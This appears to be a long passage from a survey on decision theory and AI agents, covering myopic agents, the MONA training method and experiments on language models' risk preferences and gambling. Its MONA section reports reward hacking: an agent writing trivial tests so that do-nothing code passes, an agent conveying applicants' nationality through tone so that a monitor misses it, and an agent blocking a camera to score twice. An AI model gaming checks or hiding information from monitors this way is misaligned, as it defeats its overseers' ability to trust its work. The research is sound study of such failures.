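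### A fee for each change of mind

An agent that counts only the cash it receives in the current step would never pay for a better lottery ticket, since tickets pay later. It would sell any ticket it held for a dollar. To see what violating independence adds to short sight, suppose instead that each step's reward is the rank-dependent value of the ticket the agent then holds, minus any fee. The agent starts with a ticket that pays $3,000 if the 25% event occurs, and someone charges it $100 for each switch:

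| When | Keep the ticket | Pay $100 and switch | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the event | 25% chance of $3,000: 870 | 20% chance of $4,000: 1,040 − 100 = 940 | switch |
| After the event | 80% chance of $4,000: 2,800 | $3,000 for sure: 3,000 − 100 = 2,900 | switch back |

The agent gains nothing and pays $200 if the event occurs and $100 if it does not, for an average loss of $125. An exploiter who knew the agent's weights could charge almost $170 for the first switch and $200 for the second, and so collect nearly $220 on average.

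Gustafsson points out that an exploiter who knows more than the agent can take the agent's money without showing that the agent's preferences are at fault. But a myopic machine would still pay even if a designer put a full description of both offers into its input, because its objective gives no weight to the second offer when it responds to the first.

Myopia alone does not make an agent vulnerable to the pump. If the reward were the expected utility of the agent's final wealth, the agent would accept a trade only when it raised that expected utility, given what the agent knew at the time. A series of such increases can't average out to a loss. In this tree, an agent that preferred the $4,000 ticket before the event would still prefer it afterwards, and would pay at most once. Satisfying independence protects such a myopic agent from the pump, as foresight protects other agents.

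A myopic agent that violates independence has no reason of its own to change its preferences. Suppose that, before the first switch, someone offers to rewrite them so that the agent will not switch back. A sophisticated chooser would pay up to $170 to make its later self take the gamble. The myopic agent would pay nothing, because its reward depends on the ticket it holds now, and the rewrite doesn't change that ticket.

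Nor would it learn from repeated losses. With γ = 0, the Q-learning rule reduces to

Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α[R − Q(S, A)]

The second fee lowers the agent's estimate for switching back but never changes its estimate for the first switch. Only something outside the agent, such as a designer who checks the accounts, can stop the losses.

### MONA: one-step training with an overseer's approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, use myopia deliberately. They want to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designer would not want. Some hacks take several steps, with an early action that spoils the check a later action has to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning can teach such a sequence because the later reward counts in favour of the early action. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, cuts that link and puts an overseer's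 judgement in its place:

r_MONA(s, a) = r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

The approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the agent's prospects. The agent maximises the sum for the current step only.

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Two of them used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model several generations behind Google's models of late 2026, on tasks with only two steps. Both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether the second step's reward also counted towards the first step.

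In the programming task, the agent wrote ten tests for a problem and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests for correctness but not for coverage, and the code earned a reward for the share of the agent's own tests that it passed. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to make the tests trivial. Asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with a list that was already in order, then wrote code that returned its input unchanged. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on held-out tests. (The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers had to tell it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.)

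In the loan task, the agent summarised an application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. The researchers made up the data so that the rewarded decision always matched nationality but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so an agent that did not use nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent averaged about 0.4, and the ordinary agent averaged more. A monitoring model did not detect any mention of nationality by either agent. The ordinary agent had learned to convey it through tone, describing the same finances more harshly for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers swapped the nationalities and changed nothing else, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, while the MONA agent's did not change.

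The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a four-by-four grid in which the agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees this, but an agent that first blocks the camera with a box can score twice. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final figures from data that the first team released. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward 91.5% of the time and did the intended task 7.7% of the time. With MONA, the figures were 0% and 99.9%.

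### Where the foresight sits

A one-step maximiser can act as if it had planned the whole episode if the approval it receives accounts for later rewards. Farquhar and colleagues prove this for an overseer whose approval is the average return that an optimal policy would collect from the next state onwards. The sum of immediate reward and approval that the agent maximises is then the right-hand side of the Bellman optimality equation, so its policy is optimal. They also prove that if the approval is the value of continuing with an expert's policy, the agent does at least as well as the expert.

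The agent only has to prefer higher scores to lower ones. Any forecast of later choices comes from the overseer, as does any attitude to risk over the rest of the episode, so the dynamic-choice arguments have to be applied to the overseer.

Both proofs assume that the overseer scores actions by average return. Suppose instead that the overseer uses the rank-dependent weights, and that at the start of the $3,000 tree the agent can take a sure $900 instead of entering. The same myopic agent then behaves differently under three overseers:

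| Overseer | Approval for entering | What the agent does | Value seen from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 1,040 | enters, then takes the $3,000 | 870 |
| Sophisticated | 870 | takes the $900 | 900 |
| Resolute | 1,040 | enters, then gambles | 1,040 |

The first row shows that the guarantee about experts does not extend to an overseer with these weights. The expert in this example enters and gambles, a plan worth 1,040. If the overseer scores each action on the assumption that the expert will take over afterwards, the agent enters and then takes the $3,000. That plan is worth only 870 from the start, so the agent does worse than the expert by the overseer's own measure. An overseer who maximised expected utility would give the same scores in all three roles, so the problem would not arise.

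The overseer also has to forecast the right agent's choices. In the most cautious form of approval that Farquhar and colleagues describe, the overseer asks whether an action would help if the overseer finished the task. The overseer is then forecasting their own later choices, and the agent may choose differently. In a less restrictive form, the overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues the task.

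### Approval that depends on results

The hacks can return if the overseer tries to improve the forecast by waiting to see how an action turns out. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried an approval score based on the decision that a frozen copy of the model made after reading the summary. The agent learned to slant its summaries so that the frozen copy made the rewarded decision, and nationality again affected the result. In the extreme case, where the overseer plays out the whole episode and adds up the rewards, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

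MONA thus gives up good strategies whose merit the overseer can't see in advance. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that it could have found move 37, which baffled expert observers when the program AlphaGo played it against Lee Sedol. They did not recommend the method for the systems of early 2025, whose reward hacking they thought developers could still detect and correct.

A practical overseer would probably be a trained model, so Heath replaced the perfect approval in Camera Dropbox with simple classifiers that estimated how likely each action was to lead to intended behaviour or to hacking. The best run showed no hacking but did the intended task only 11.9% of the time. The absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that fails at nearly everything has few chances to hack. Heath ran most settings only once and trained the agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million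 in the original, so longer training could still lead to either competence or hacking.

### Far-sighted behaviour from a one-step objective

A myopic objective determines what training rewards, but the resulting policy may still act in ways that serve later steps. Farquhar and colleagues point to language models, which learn to predict one token at a time yet write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that a model may have goals from other parts of its training and pursue multi-step hacks that the one-step reward never encouraged. A model may also carry out the first half of a hack without looking for one, because that half scores well by itself. They consider this much less dangerous than a model searching for a hack.

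Recommendation systems can also acquire a long effective horizon while choosing only one step ahead. Suppose a program scores each video by how much the user watches over the following month. This watch time depends on the program's later recommendations, so the score estimates the video's long-run value under the current policy. Picking the video with the highest score improves the policy, and retraining on data from the new policy repeats the improvement. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) points out that in a simple version of this cycle, the program converges to the policy that full reinforcement learning would find. Its effective horizon is then the longest one in its metrics. As of 2024, it was unknown how far this happens in real systems, where such scores are hard to estimate and users change.

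The training process can also add a longer horizon. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes small tests in which a program can raise its score either by doing its task better or by changing the data it will meet later. A learner may not use the second method until the training method changes. Population-based training, which runs many copies and replaces the weaker ones with variants of the stronger, often led learners to use it. Selection among copies depends on their later performance, even if no copy considers later performance when it chooses. The same kind of selection could, in principle, remove agents that keep paying to change their minds.

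In the most direct test so far, the models' behaviour matched the objective they were trained on. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *Agentic In-Context Learning*, trained small transformers to identify a hidden target by paying for readings from unreliable tools. They then compared the models' choices with those of known rules, in situations where the rules lead to different choices. Models rewarded for the final answer chose most like an exact planner. Models rewarded for each step's immediate progress chose most like a rule that values a reading only by how much it would improve a guess made straight afterwards. As the researchers gave later progress more weight, the models switched from the second pattern to the first at a discount rate between 0.5 and 0.7.

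Wu and colleagues found the same contrast when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an old and tiny language model by late-2026 standards, on ordinary-language descriptions of the tools. Farquhar and colleagues report supporting evidence from Camera Dropbox, where MONA training removed the hack even from a policy that began by hacking every time. But a grid-world policy has no other training to draw on, and the Qwen model chose from a fixed menu with each tool's reliability stated. A large model that can choose its actions freely has many more opportunities to apply planning habits it learned elsewhere.

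## Language models choosing between lotteries

Most of the agents described so far choose by a rule that a designer wrote down, such as taking the action with the highest CVaR. A language model has no such rule. It is a neural network trained to predict the next token of a text from the preceding tokens. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that it acquires its algorithms in training rather than from a programmer. A language-model agent is such a network connected to software that carries out the actions it writes and adds the results to its context. This loop does not require the agent to look up a utility or a value before it chooses.

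Developers usually then train the network on rewards, such as rewards for answers that people prefer or for correct solutions to mathematical problems. The objective may then be expected reward, which satisfies independence. But the model is rewarded for its answer and doesn't receive the dollars mentioned in the question. If developers reward a model for answering as most people would, it gets the most reward in the $3,000 problem by giving the usual human answers. A model that maximised its expected reward perfectly would then violate independence in its answers, so a tester has to examine the answers as well as the training objective.

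### Reading a preference from a token

At each step the network gives every possible token a score, called a logit, and the software draws one token with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and the temperature τ sets how random the draw is. If the model must answer "A" or "B", the logarithm of the odds of A against B is (u_A − u_B)/τ. A tester who can see the logits can therefore measure the strength of a preference in one run.

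In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) did this with seven open-weight models: Gemma 2 9B, Gemma 4 31B, Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Ministral 3 8B, and Qwen3 8B and 14B. For GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, they relied mainly on repeated answers. All twelve models answered with a single token, without reasoning first, and all are weaker than the leading models of late 2026. The models chose between portfolios, such as one with an expected return of 5% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another with 12% and 20%.

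### Rankings that rarely go in circles

The models were nearly always transitive. When a model ranked one portfolio above a second and the second above a third, it ranked the first above the third in at least 95% of cases, except for Claude Haiku 4.5, which did so in 86%. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) had found similar results for preferences among 500 described outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot. They tested 18 open and 5 proprietary models, including GPT-4o, all now about two years or more behind current models. Preference cycles were rarer in larger models, and made up less than 1% of sampled triples in the largest.

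Newer models also have consistent rankings. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single utility ranking to the choices of GPT-5.4-mini, Kimi K2.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and four others, and the ranking predicted 94% of the choices left out of the fit. These models are mostly smaller or older than the best models of late 2026. Their consistency may not hold when the questions are asked differently. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) compared models' valuations of items with their choices between offers and concluded that no single dollar utility accounts for both.

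Completeness is harder to assess because each group measures something different. Mazeika and colleagues measure how decisive a model is, while Buchanan and Foster measure how much probability it gives to the permitted answers. An agent that ranks lotteries by CVaR or by rank-dependent utility is also complete and transitive but can violate independence, so good scores on these axioms don't show that a model satisfies independence.

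### Tests of independence

One of Buchanan and Foster's measures is called independence, but it concerns irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding a clearly worse third portfolio to the menu not change the odds of choosing one of the first two over the other. The models scored between 0.12 and 0.92, where 1 is perfect. These scores show a real defect, but the independence axiom is about mixing a third lottery into each option, not adding one to the menu.

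Buchanan and Foster estimate a utility function that satisfies the independence axiom. They score a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ as μ − β(σ² + μ²), which is the expected value of a quadratic utility. This score fits the open-weight models well. However, μ² is small next to σ² in most of their portfolios, so the rule μ − βσ², which penalises variance and violates independence, would probably fit almost as well.

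*Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) directly tests the independence axiom on Qwen3 4B and 8B, a Llama 3.1 model and Olmo 3 7B, all of which are small and far behind the leading models. Each model first chose between two options, then between mixtures of each with the same third option, and a reversal counted as a violation. Versions that wrote out their reasoning before answering did better than those that did not.

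This result is weaker than it looks because the prompts tell the model to maximise its monetary gain. That instruction already implies a ranking that satisfies independence, so the test measures how well the model follows it. The printed example is also easy, offering a 67% chance of $30 or a 67% chance of $20, with $10 otherwise in both cases. The first option is better whatever one's attitude to risk, and even an agent that makes the usual human choices in the $3,000 problem would pass.

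Tak and colleagues' later experiments are more informative because their prompts state no goal. The researchers estimated the decision weight that Qwen3 4B gave to each probability from the sure amounts it treated as equal to various gambles. With reasoning on, the weights were close to the probabilities, as expected utility requires. When told to pretend to be afraid, the model gave low weights even to high probabilities. Weights that differ from the probabilities in this way generally violate independence, so the context can determine whether the axiom holds for this model.

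Mazeika and colleagues estimated models' utilities for outcomes and for lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100, then checked whether each lottery's utility equalled the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. The discrepancy shrank as models became more capable. But they inferred the size of each utility difference from how often a model preferred one outcome to another, and independence implies only that averaging works on some utility scale, which need not be this one. Violations can also be systematic even when the average discrepancy is small. In Chambers and Echenique's example, an agent showed the common ratio effect although its measured departure from expected utility was only about 4% of the scale.

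The least favourable evidence comes from *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025), which mapped the preferences of Gemma 2 9B over all lotteries with the same three prizes. Each such lottery is a point in a triangle. If the prizes have utilities u₁ < u₂ < u₃ and probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃, expected utility is

u₂ − p₁(u₂ − u₁) + p₃(u₃ − u₂)

This is linear in p₁ and p₃, so lotteries of equal value lie on parallel straight lines. The model's preferences resembled neither that pattern nor the one that cumulative prospect theory predicts. The comparison was qualitative, and Gemma 2 9B is a small model from 2024.

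Some tests that sound relevant do not bear on the independence axiom. *Instructed to Bias* (2023) describes an early test of the certainty effect, people's attraction to sure things. The test replaces the less valuable of two gambles with a sure payment of its expected value. A risk-averse expected-utility maximiser may well switch to this option, because it prefers the sure payment to the gamble it replaced.

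### Random answers that look like violations

A model that samples its answers can show the common ratio effect even if its logits follow expected utility exactly. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, explain the problem for human experiments. Suppose the sure $3,000 has an expected utility 2 units above that of the 80% chance of $4,000, and random noise affects each choice. Dividing both chances of winning by four reduces the difference to 0.5 units, but the noise stays the same size, so it reverses more choices.

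If the units are logits and the temperature is 1, the model takes the sure $3,000 in 88% of runs but the 25% chance of $3,000 in only 62%. A tester who paired independent runs would see the usual human pattern (the sure sum, then the $4,000 gamble) 33% of the time and the opposite pattern 7% of the time, and could easily mistake this for a violation of independence. Buchanan and Foster prove that drawing a token from the logits is equivalent to adding independent noise to each logit and taking the highest, so the same problem applies to single-token answers.

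Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend looking only at which option the agent chooses more than half the time. An expected-utility maximiser with this kind of noise has the same majority choice in both problems, as happens here, with 88% and 62%. By this standard, 41% of 143 experiments on people show the common ratio effect and 7% show its reverse, whereas a survey using looser criteria had counted 78% as consistent with the effect. They also warn against using average valuations, because under some kinds of noise expected utility is compatible with almost any averages. A tester who wants a model's indifference point should therefore offer many sure amounts and find the one at which the choices split evenly.

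Noise does not always create this bias. If an agent's utility function varies between runs but it calculates expected utility correctly each time, dividing both chances by four does not change how often it chooses each lottery. A model that settles on an attitude to risk while reasoning, and then calculates, might behave this way. Even a difference between 88% and 62% would then count against independence.

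### Labels and order

Taking a model's majority choice does not correct for a preference for one label. Buchanan and Foster gave the models menus in which A and B were the same portfolio. An unbiased model would split its probability evenly between the labels, but Gemma 4 31B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite put nearly all of it on one. Buchanan and Foster note that the bias is harmless when the options are identical. It matters when the options are nearly equal in value, and scaling down the chances of winning brings them closer together in value.

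Suppose the noisy model above also has a bias of 1 logit against whichever option comes first:

| Position of the $3,000 option | Takes $3,000 for sure | Takes a 25% chance of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 73% | 38% |
| Second | 95% | 82% |
| Average of both orders | 84% | 60% |

A tester who always listed the $3,000 option first would find a reversal even by the stricter standard. Averaging over both orders removes the reversal. With access to logits, the tester can instead isolate the preference by taking half the difference between the A-minus-B gaps in the two orders, which cancels the bias. Buchanan and Foster do this for most of their measures, and Mazeika and colleagues also swap the options.

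In one extreme case, a version of Olmo 3 7B seemed indifferent between an urn with known odds and one with unknown odds, but Tak and colleagues found that it was mostly following the order of the options. Most of their other models nearly always chose the known urn. This is consistent with the ambiguity aversion for which Elga and Gustafsson built their money pump, but also with two other explanations. Because every bet paid on red, a model might have chosen the known urn because it expected fewer red balls in the unknown one. Or it might have been indifferent and broken ties in favour of the known urn.

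A model may also have no settled preference between two lotteries. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) describes Levi's 1986 proposal to explain violations of independence, such as the common ratio effect, by giving up completeness instead. On this view, an agent can choose the 20% chance of $4,000 without preferring it. One way to check is to add a few dollars to the other option. If the model was merely indifferent, it should then choose that option whichever one is listed first.

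### Familiar problems

The $3,000 problem and similar problems appear in many textbooks, so a model may reproduce a famous answer. *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents* (2023) offers evidence of this from a "mirror" task, which looks like a lottery but involves no risk, so the only sensible valuation is the expected value. GPT-3.5-Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku, both long obsolete, overvalued small probabilities and undervalued large ones in the lotteries, and made the same errors in the mirror task. Attitudes to risk cannot explain the mirror-task errors, and the models probably responded to that task as if it were the standard experiment. More capable models gave valuations close to the expected value in both tasks.

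Testers can change the numbers or tell the model what other people chose. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026) uses invented majorities, reporting in one condition that most people rejected a lottery and in another that most accepted it. Testers could use the same method for the common ratio effect. If a model's choices followed whichever majority the prompt reported, they would be poor evidence of its own preferences.

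### What survives in newer models

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, altered three classic pairs of lotteries to make memorised answers less useful, and gave them to 20 models in both orders. The models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reason before answering, were hardly affected by order and chose very much as an agent that maximises expected payoff would. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 were much more sensitive to order and wording. Comparisons between open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning explained the difference between the groups. All of these models are older than the leading ones of late 2026.

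Ge and colleagues also estimated how the models weighted probabilities, on a scale where 1 means no distortion. The three reasoning models scored 0.81 to 0.84 when the prompt stated the probabilities, and 0.99 or 1.00 when it listed past payoffs from the same lotteries. Three pairs of lotteries are too few to estimate four parameters reliably, and Ge and colleagues advise caution, so the lower scores do not establish a violation of independence.

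The most recent results are those of Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*. They offered recent models, though not the very strongest of late 2026, an even chance of 20 tokens (here a made-up currency) or nothing, against sure amounts from 5 to 15. Changing the order of the options did not move the switching point of GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash or Grok 4.6 at all. Nor, leaving aside the most variable fifth of the prompts, did dozens of changes in wording move it noticeably. For Claude Opus 5, order moved it by 0.95 tokens, and showing the sure amounts together instead of separately moved it by 1.46. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but its figures measure variation, so higher means less stable.)

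Mikaelson and colleagues suggest that newer models are stable because they calculate expected values. Older OpenAI models came closer to the expected value when the prompt format made the calculation easier, for example by asking for reasoning. If they are right, this is the best available evidence that some current models satisfy independence, because any agent that maximises expected value satisfies it.

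The evidence is still indirect, because every gamble had even odds and the common ratio effect depends on how an agent treats probabilities of different sizes. The models also stop maximising expected value when the sums are large. Instead of a gamble with even odds of paying $5 million or $15 million, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash would accept about $8.5 million for certain, 15% less than the gamble's expected value. This could result from a curved utility function, which is consistent with independence, or from a decision weight of 0.35 instead of 0.5 on the better outcome, which would violate it.

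A similar problem arises in realistic scenarios, where some models consistently refused to risk a disaster, such as the closure of a bridge or the seizure of a bank, whatever the expected value. They might be giving priority to avoiding the disaster, which is compatible with independence, or considering only the worst possible outcome, which is not. A tester could distinguish these explanations by offering two otherwise identical options, one with a 1% chance of disaster and the other with a 2% chance. A model that gives priority to avoiding the disaster would choose the 1% risk, while one that considers only the worst outcome would be indifferent.

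### Reduction

No published experiment appears to have tested reduction directly, by giving a language model the same lottery in one stage and in two. Mazeika and colleagues came closest. They used 20 two-step processes, in which each of two starting situations leads to a good or a bad ending with stated probabilities, and found that larger models valued the starting situations roughly according to the endings they led to. But each starting situation is a single lottery over the endings, and the researchers did not compare it with a two-stage version that had the same final probabilities.

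The commitment and one-stage versions of the $3,000 problem would make a suitable pair of prompts:

- **Two stages:** There is a 75% chance that you get nothing. Otherwise you get the prize you choose now, and you cannot change your choice later. Option A is $3,000. Option B is an 80% chance of $4,000, settled by a second draw. You will learn the result and receive any money at noon tomorrow.
- **One stage:** Choose a prize, settled by a single draw. Option A is a 25% chance of $3,000. Option B is a 20% chance of $4,000. You will learn the result and receive any money at noon tomorrow.

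The tester should give each prompt to separate copies of the model many times, with the options in both orders, and compare the majority choices. Less familiar numbers would guard against memorised answers. For example, the first draw could leave a 30% chance of going on to a choice between a certain $2,600 and a 77% chance of $3,700. The matching one-stage choice would be between a 30% chance of $2,600 and a 23.1% chance of $3,700.

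A model that maximises expected value will pass the test. The test is most useful for a model that takes the sure $3,000 in a fresh choice but the $4,000 gamble in the one-stage version. If it takes the $3,000 in the two-stage version, it violates reduction. If it takes the gamble instead, it must violate one of the other two assumptions.

A model could also answer the two prompts differently because of bad arithmetic. Ku and colleagues stress that a model's performance on one question may not reflect its competence, so the tester should ask another copy of the model for the overall chance of winning $4,000 in the two-stage version. If it reliably answers 20% and the choices still differ, a multiplication mistake is unlikely to be the cause. The tester should also run the prompts with reasoning on and off, because a model that multiplies the probabilities as it reasons has turned the first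 prompt into the second before it chooses.

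## Language models in repeated gambles

Repeated gambles can show whether a model keeps to a plan or lets its past affect its choices, which a single choice between lotteries cannot show because there is no later choice to compare it with. The most detailed experiment of this kind is in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (Lee, Shin and colleagues, 2025), where six models played a slot machine on which players lose money on average. The paper uses "addiction" to mean only a pattern of choices, such as raising bets after losses, and does not claim that the models feel cravings.

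### Who sets the stake

Each game starts with $100. In every round the model either bets or stops, and the game ends when it stops or runs out of money. A bet has a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so it loses 10% of the stake on average (0.3 × 3 − 1 = −0.1). An agent that maximises expected money therefore stops at once.

The stake was always $10 in half of the games, and the model chose a stake from $5 to $100 in the other half. Lee and colleagues combined each of these two betting rules with 32 prompts, which they made by including or leaving out five elements: an instruction to set a target, an instruction to maximise reward, a hint that a hidden pattern may exist, the payout, and the chance of winning. Each model played each of the 64 combinations 50 times.

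| Model | Bankrupt, $10 stake | Bankrupt, own stake | Average own stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $23.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $10.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $44.80 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $17.60 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $20.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $23.80 |

All six models are small or old by the standards of late 2026. The rates in the first column are low partly because a model that bets $10 at a time must lose at least ten times to go bankrupt, and most of the models stopped long before that.

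Lee and colleagues ran a second comparison with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash to separate the effect of choosing the stake from the effect of its size. One group of games used a fixed stake of $10, $30, $50 or $70, and the other let the model bet any amount up to that figure. At every limit, the average bankruptcy rate across the three models was higher when they could choose, by 7 to 45 percentage points, even though they bet less per round. At the $70 limit, Gemini staked $48 on average when it could choose and went bankrupt in 62% of games, compared with 20% with the fixed stake. It played about twice as many rounds when it could choose.

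### Stakes after losses and wins

Loss chasing is the habit of betting more in order to win back what one has lost. Lee and colleagues measure it through the stake as a share of the balance. If rₜ is that share in round t, their score is the average, over all losses that the model followed with another bet, of

max(0, (rₜ₊₁ − rₜ)/rₜ)

When models set their own stakes, the share of their balance that they staked rose by 58% after a single loss and by 28% after a single win. Under the fixed stake, the share rose by 10% after a single loss. It cannot rise after a win, because the balance grows and the stake does not.

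These figures overstate how strongly the models reacted. As Lee and colleagues note, the share can rise after a loss simply because the balance has fallen. The score also counts every fall in the share as zero, so random variation alone makes it positive. A program that started with $100 and tossed a coin each round to choose between a $10 and a $20 stake would score an average rise of 40% after a loss and 17% after a win. The models scored higher, but without knowing how much their stakes varied at random, one cannot say how much of the rise was a response to winning or losing.

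The same doubt applies to the house-money effect, the tendency of people to take more risk with money they have just won. A 28% rise after wins would fit the effect, but it could also be noise. Some of the models' written reasoning resembles the effect more closely. After doubling its money to $200 in another task, GPT-4o-mini set itself a target of $500 "to provide a substantial buffer for future rounds". Phrases about recovering losses also became more common in five of the six models when they could set the stake. But the count relies on keywords, and one reply that Lee and colleagues print as an example of loss recovery warns against the temptation to raise the bet.

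### Targets that move

In each round of the second task, the models could leave with their money or choose one of three gambles. The gambles paid 9 times the investment with a 10% chance, 3.6 times with a 25% chance, or 1.8 times with a 50% chance, so each lost 10% on average and they differed only in risk. When the prompt told the models to set their own goal, the bankruptcy rate rose from about 19% to about 36%. An instruction to maximise reward had no such effect.

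The models also raised their goals during play in 48% to 50% of games with the goal instruction and 11% to 17% of games without it. A stricter count, limited to goals the model stated outright, gives 25% to 37% with the instruction and about zero without it.

A model that plans to stop at $150 but aims for $200 once it gets there violates dynamic consistency only if stopping at $150 was the plan it ranked highest. The slot-machine prompt instructed the model to set a target and act on it, so a target produced to satisfy that instruction may be weak evidence of the model's preferences. A model might also follow a rule such as "aim for a third more than I have now", which never lets it stop while it is winning. The planner that always looks two steps ahead, and so never collects its reward, fails in a similar way.

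### Choosing once or choosing every round

The experiment closest to the four-version test gave Llama 3.1 8B a little more freedom under each of four betting rules. The model could still stop at any point under all four.

| Betting rule | Bankrupt | Games with any bet | Average stake | Bet again after first loss | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stake set at $70 | 2% | 61% | $67.80 | 18% | 1.0 |
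| Model picks a stake once, up to $70 | 5% | 87% | $36.60 | 45% | 1.9 |
| Model picks every round, up to $70 | 85% | 97% | $30.90 | 100% | 15.9 |
| Model picks every round, up to $100 | 80% | 96% | $31.10 | 100% | 15.1 |

Neither letting the model pick its stake nor raising the limit made much difference to the number of bankruptcies. Nearly all of the increase came when the model could pick again after seeing the result. Lee and colleagues conclude that variable betting causes bankruptcy by letting the model choose its stake after a loss.

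Picking a stake once is like committing to a plan at the start of the $3,000 problem, and picking one every round is like choosing at each node. The model would be dynamically inconsistent if it would have committed to modest bets and an early exit but preferred to keep betting after it had lost.

One simpler explanation, though, is that many games under the fixed stake involved no bet. This matters little for the table above, because among games with at least one bet, the bankruptcy rates under the first three rules are 3%, 6% and 88%. It matters more in a repeat of the comparison between fixed and revisable stakes, where bankruptcy rose from 6% to 82% for Llama and from 1% to 15% for Gemma 2 9B. Only 56 of Llama's 100 fixed-stake games and 21 of Gemma's included a bet, and one bankruptcy in 21 games is too little data for a useful comparison.

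A more serious problem is that the betting rules offer different options after a loss. Suppose the model picks $40 and loses, leaving $60. If it must keep its stake, it can either bet $40 again, which is two thirds of its money, or stop. If it can pick again, it can also bet $5. An agent that always likes betting up to 40% of its balance, and never more, would stop after one round under the first rule and play many rounds under the second, even though its preferences stayed the same. The fixed $70 stake is more extreme, because after one loss the only bet left is the entire remaining $30.

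A full plan for this game specifies what to bet, and when to stop, after every sequence of wins and losses, so picking a stake once is also not the same as choosing a plan. None of the rules let Llama commit to "bet $30, then stop if I lose", so its behaviour does not show whether it would have chosen to.

### When a reaction to a loss is legitimate

Raising the stake after a loss need not violate history-independence either, because a loss changes the balance, which determines what can still happen. An agent that cares only about finishing with at least $140 does best, or very nearly so, by staking just enough to get there with one win. It bets $20 when it has $100, $30 if it loses and has $80 left, and $45 if it loses again and has $50 left, so its stake grows from 20% of its balance to 38% and then 90%. This is severe loss chasing by Lee and colleagues' measure. Yet the agent maximises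 expected utility (1 for reaching $140, 0 otherwise), and it would bet the same amounts if it had started with $80 or $50.

Lee and colleagues found some evidence that a model's bets do depend on its balance. When they removed the component of Gemma's internal activations that tracks the balance, Gemma's average stake rose by about 5% of the balance. The same intervention had no clear effect on Llama, the model in the four-rule comparison.

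Only 8 of the 32 slot-machine prompts stated both the payout and the chance of winning. Under the others, a model could reasonably treat past wins and losses as evidence of how good the machine was, although a loss should then usually make it bet less. Not knowing the odds explains only part of the betting, since prompts that stated both figures had bankruptcy rates just 5 to 8 percentage points lower than other prompts with the same number of added elements. In a separate run where models chose their own stakes, telling them that the game loses money on average and that stopping at once is best reduced the bankruptcy rate from 82% to 47% for Llama and from 32% to 2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of the apparent taste for gambling was therefore a failure to work out or use the expected value.

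### What a cleaner test would hold constant

A cleaner test would keep the odds, the balance and the available options the same, and change only when the model chooses and what it knows about the past. For example, the software could start with $100 and place a first bet of $30 for the model. If that bet wins, the game ends with $160. If it loses, the model has $70 and can stop or make one last bet at the same odds:

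| Choice after the loss | Final balance, seen after the loss | Final balance, seen from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | $70 | 30%: $160, 70%: $70 |
| Bet $10 | 30%: $90, 70%: $60 | 30%: $160, 21%: $90, 49%: $60 |
| Bet $30 | 30%: $130, 70%: $40 | 30%: $160, 21%: $130, 49%: $40 |

The four-version test then applies directly. In the node version the model chooses after the loss, and in the commitment version it chooses before the first bet. In the one-stage version it chooses among the lotteries in the last column. In the fresh version it starts with $70 and is not told about the lost $30. If the model bets more in the node version than in the fresh version, it is chasing its loss, because its balance is the same in both.

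The prompt for the fresh version would need careful wording. Lee and colleagues' prompt gave the initial funds and the result of every round, and could include a line such as "Currently 4 consecutive losses", which draws attention to the history a model is supposed to ignore. For stronger models, the tester would also have to raise the payout until the model sometimes bets, because a model that maximises expected money stops in all four versions.

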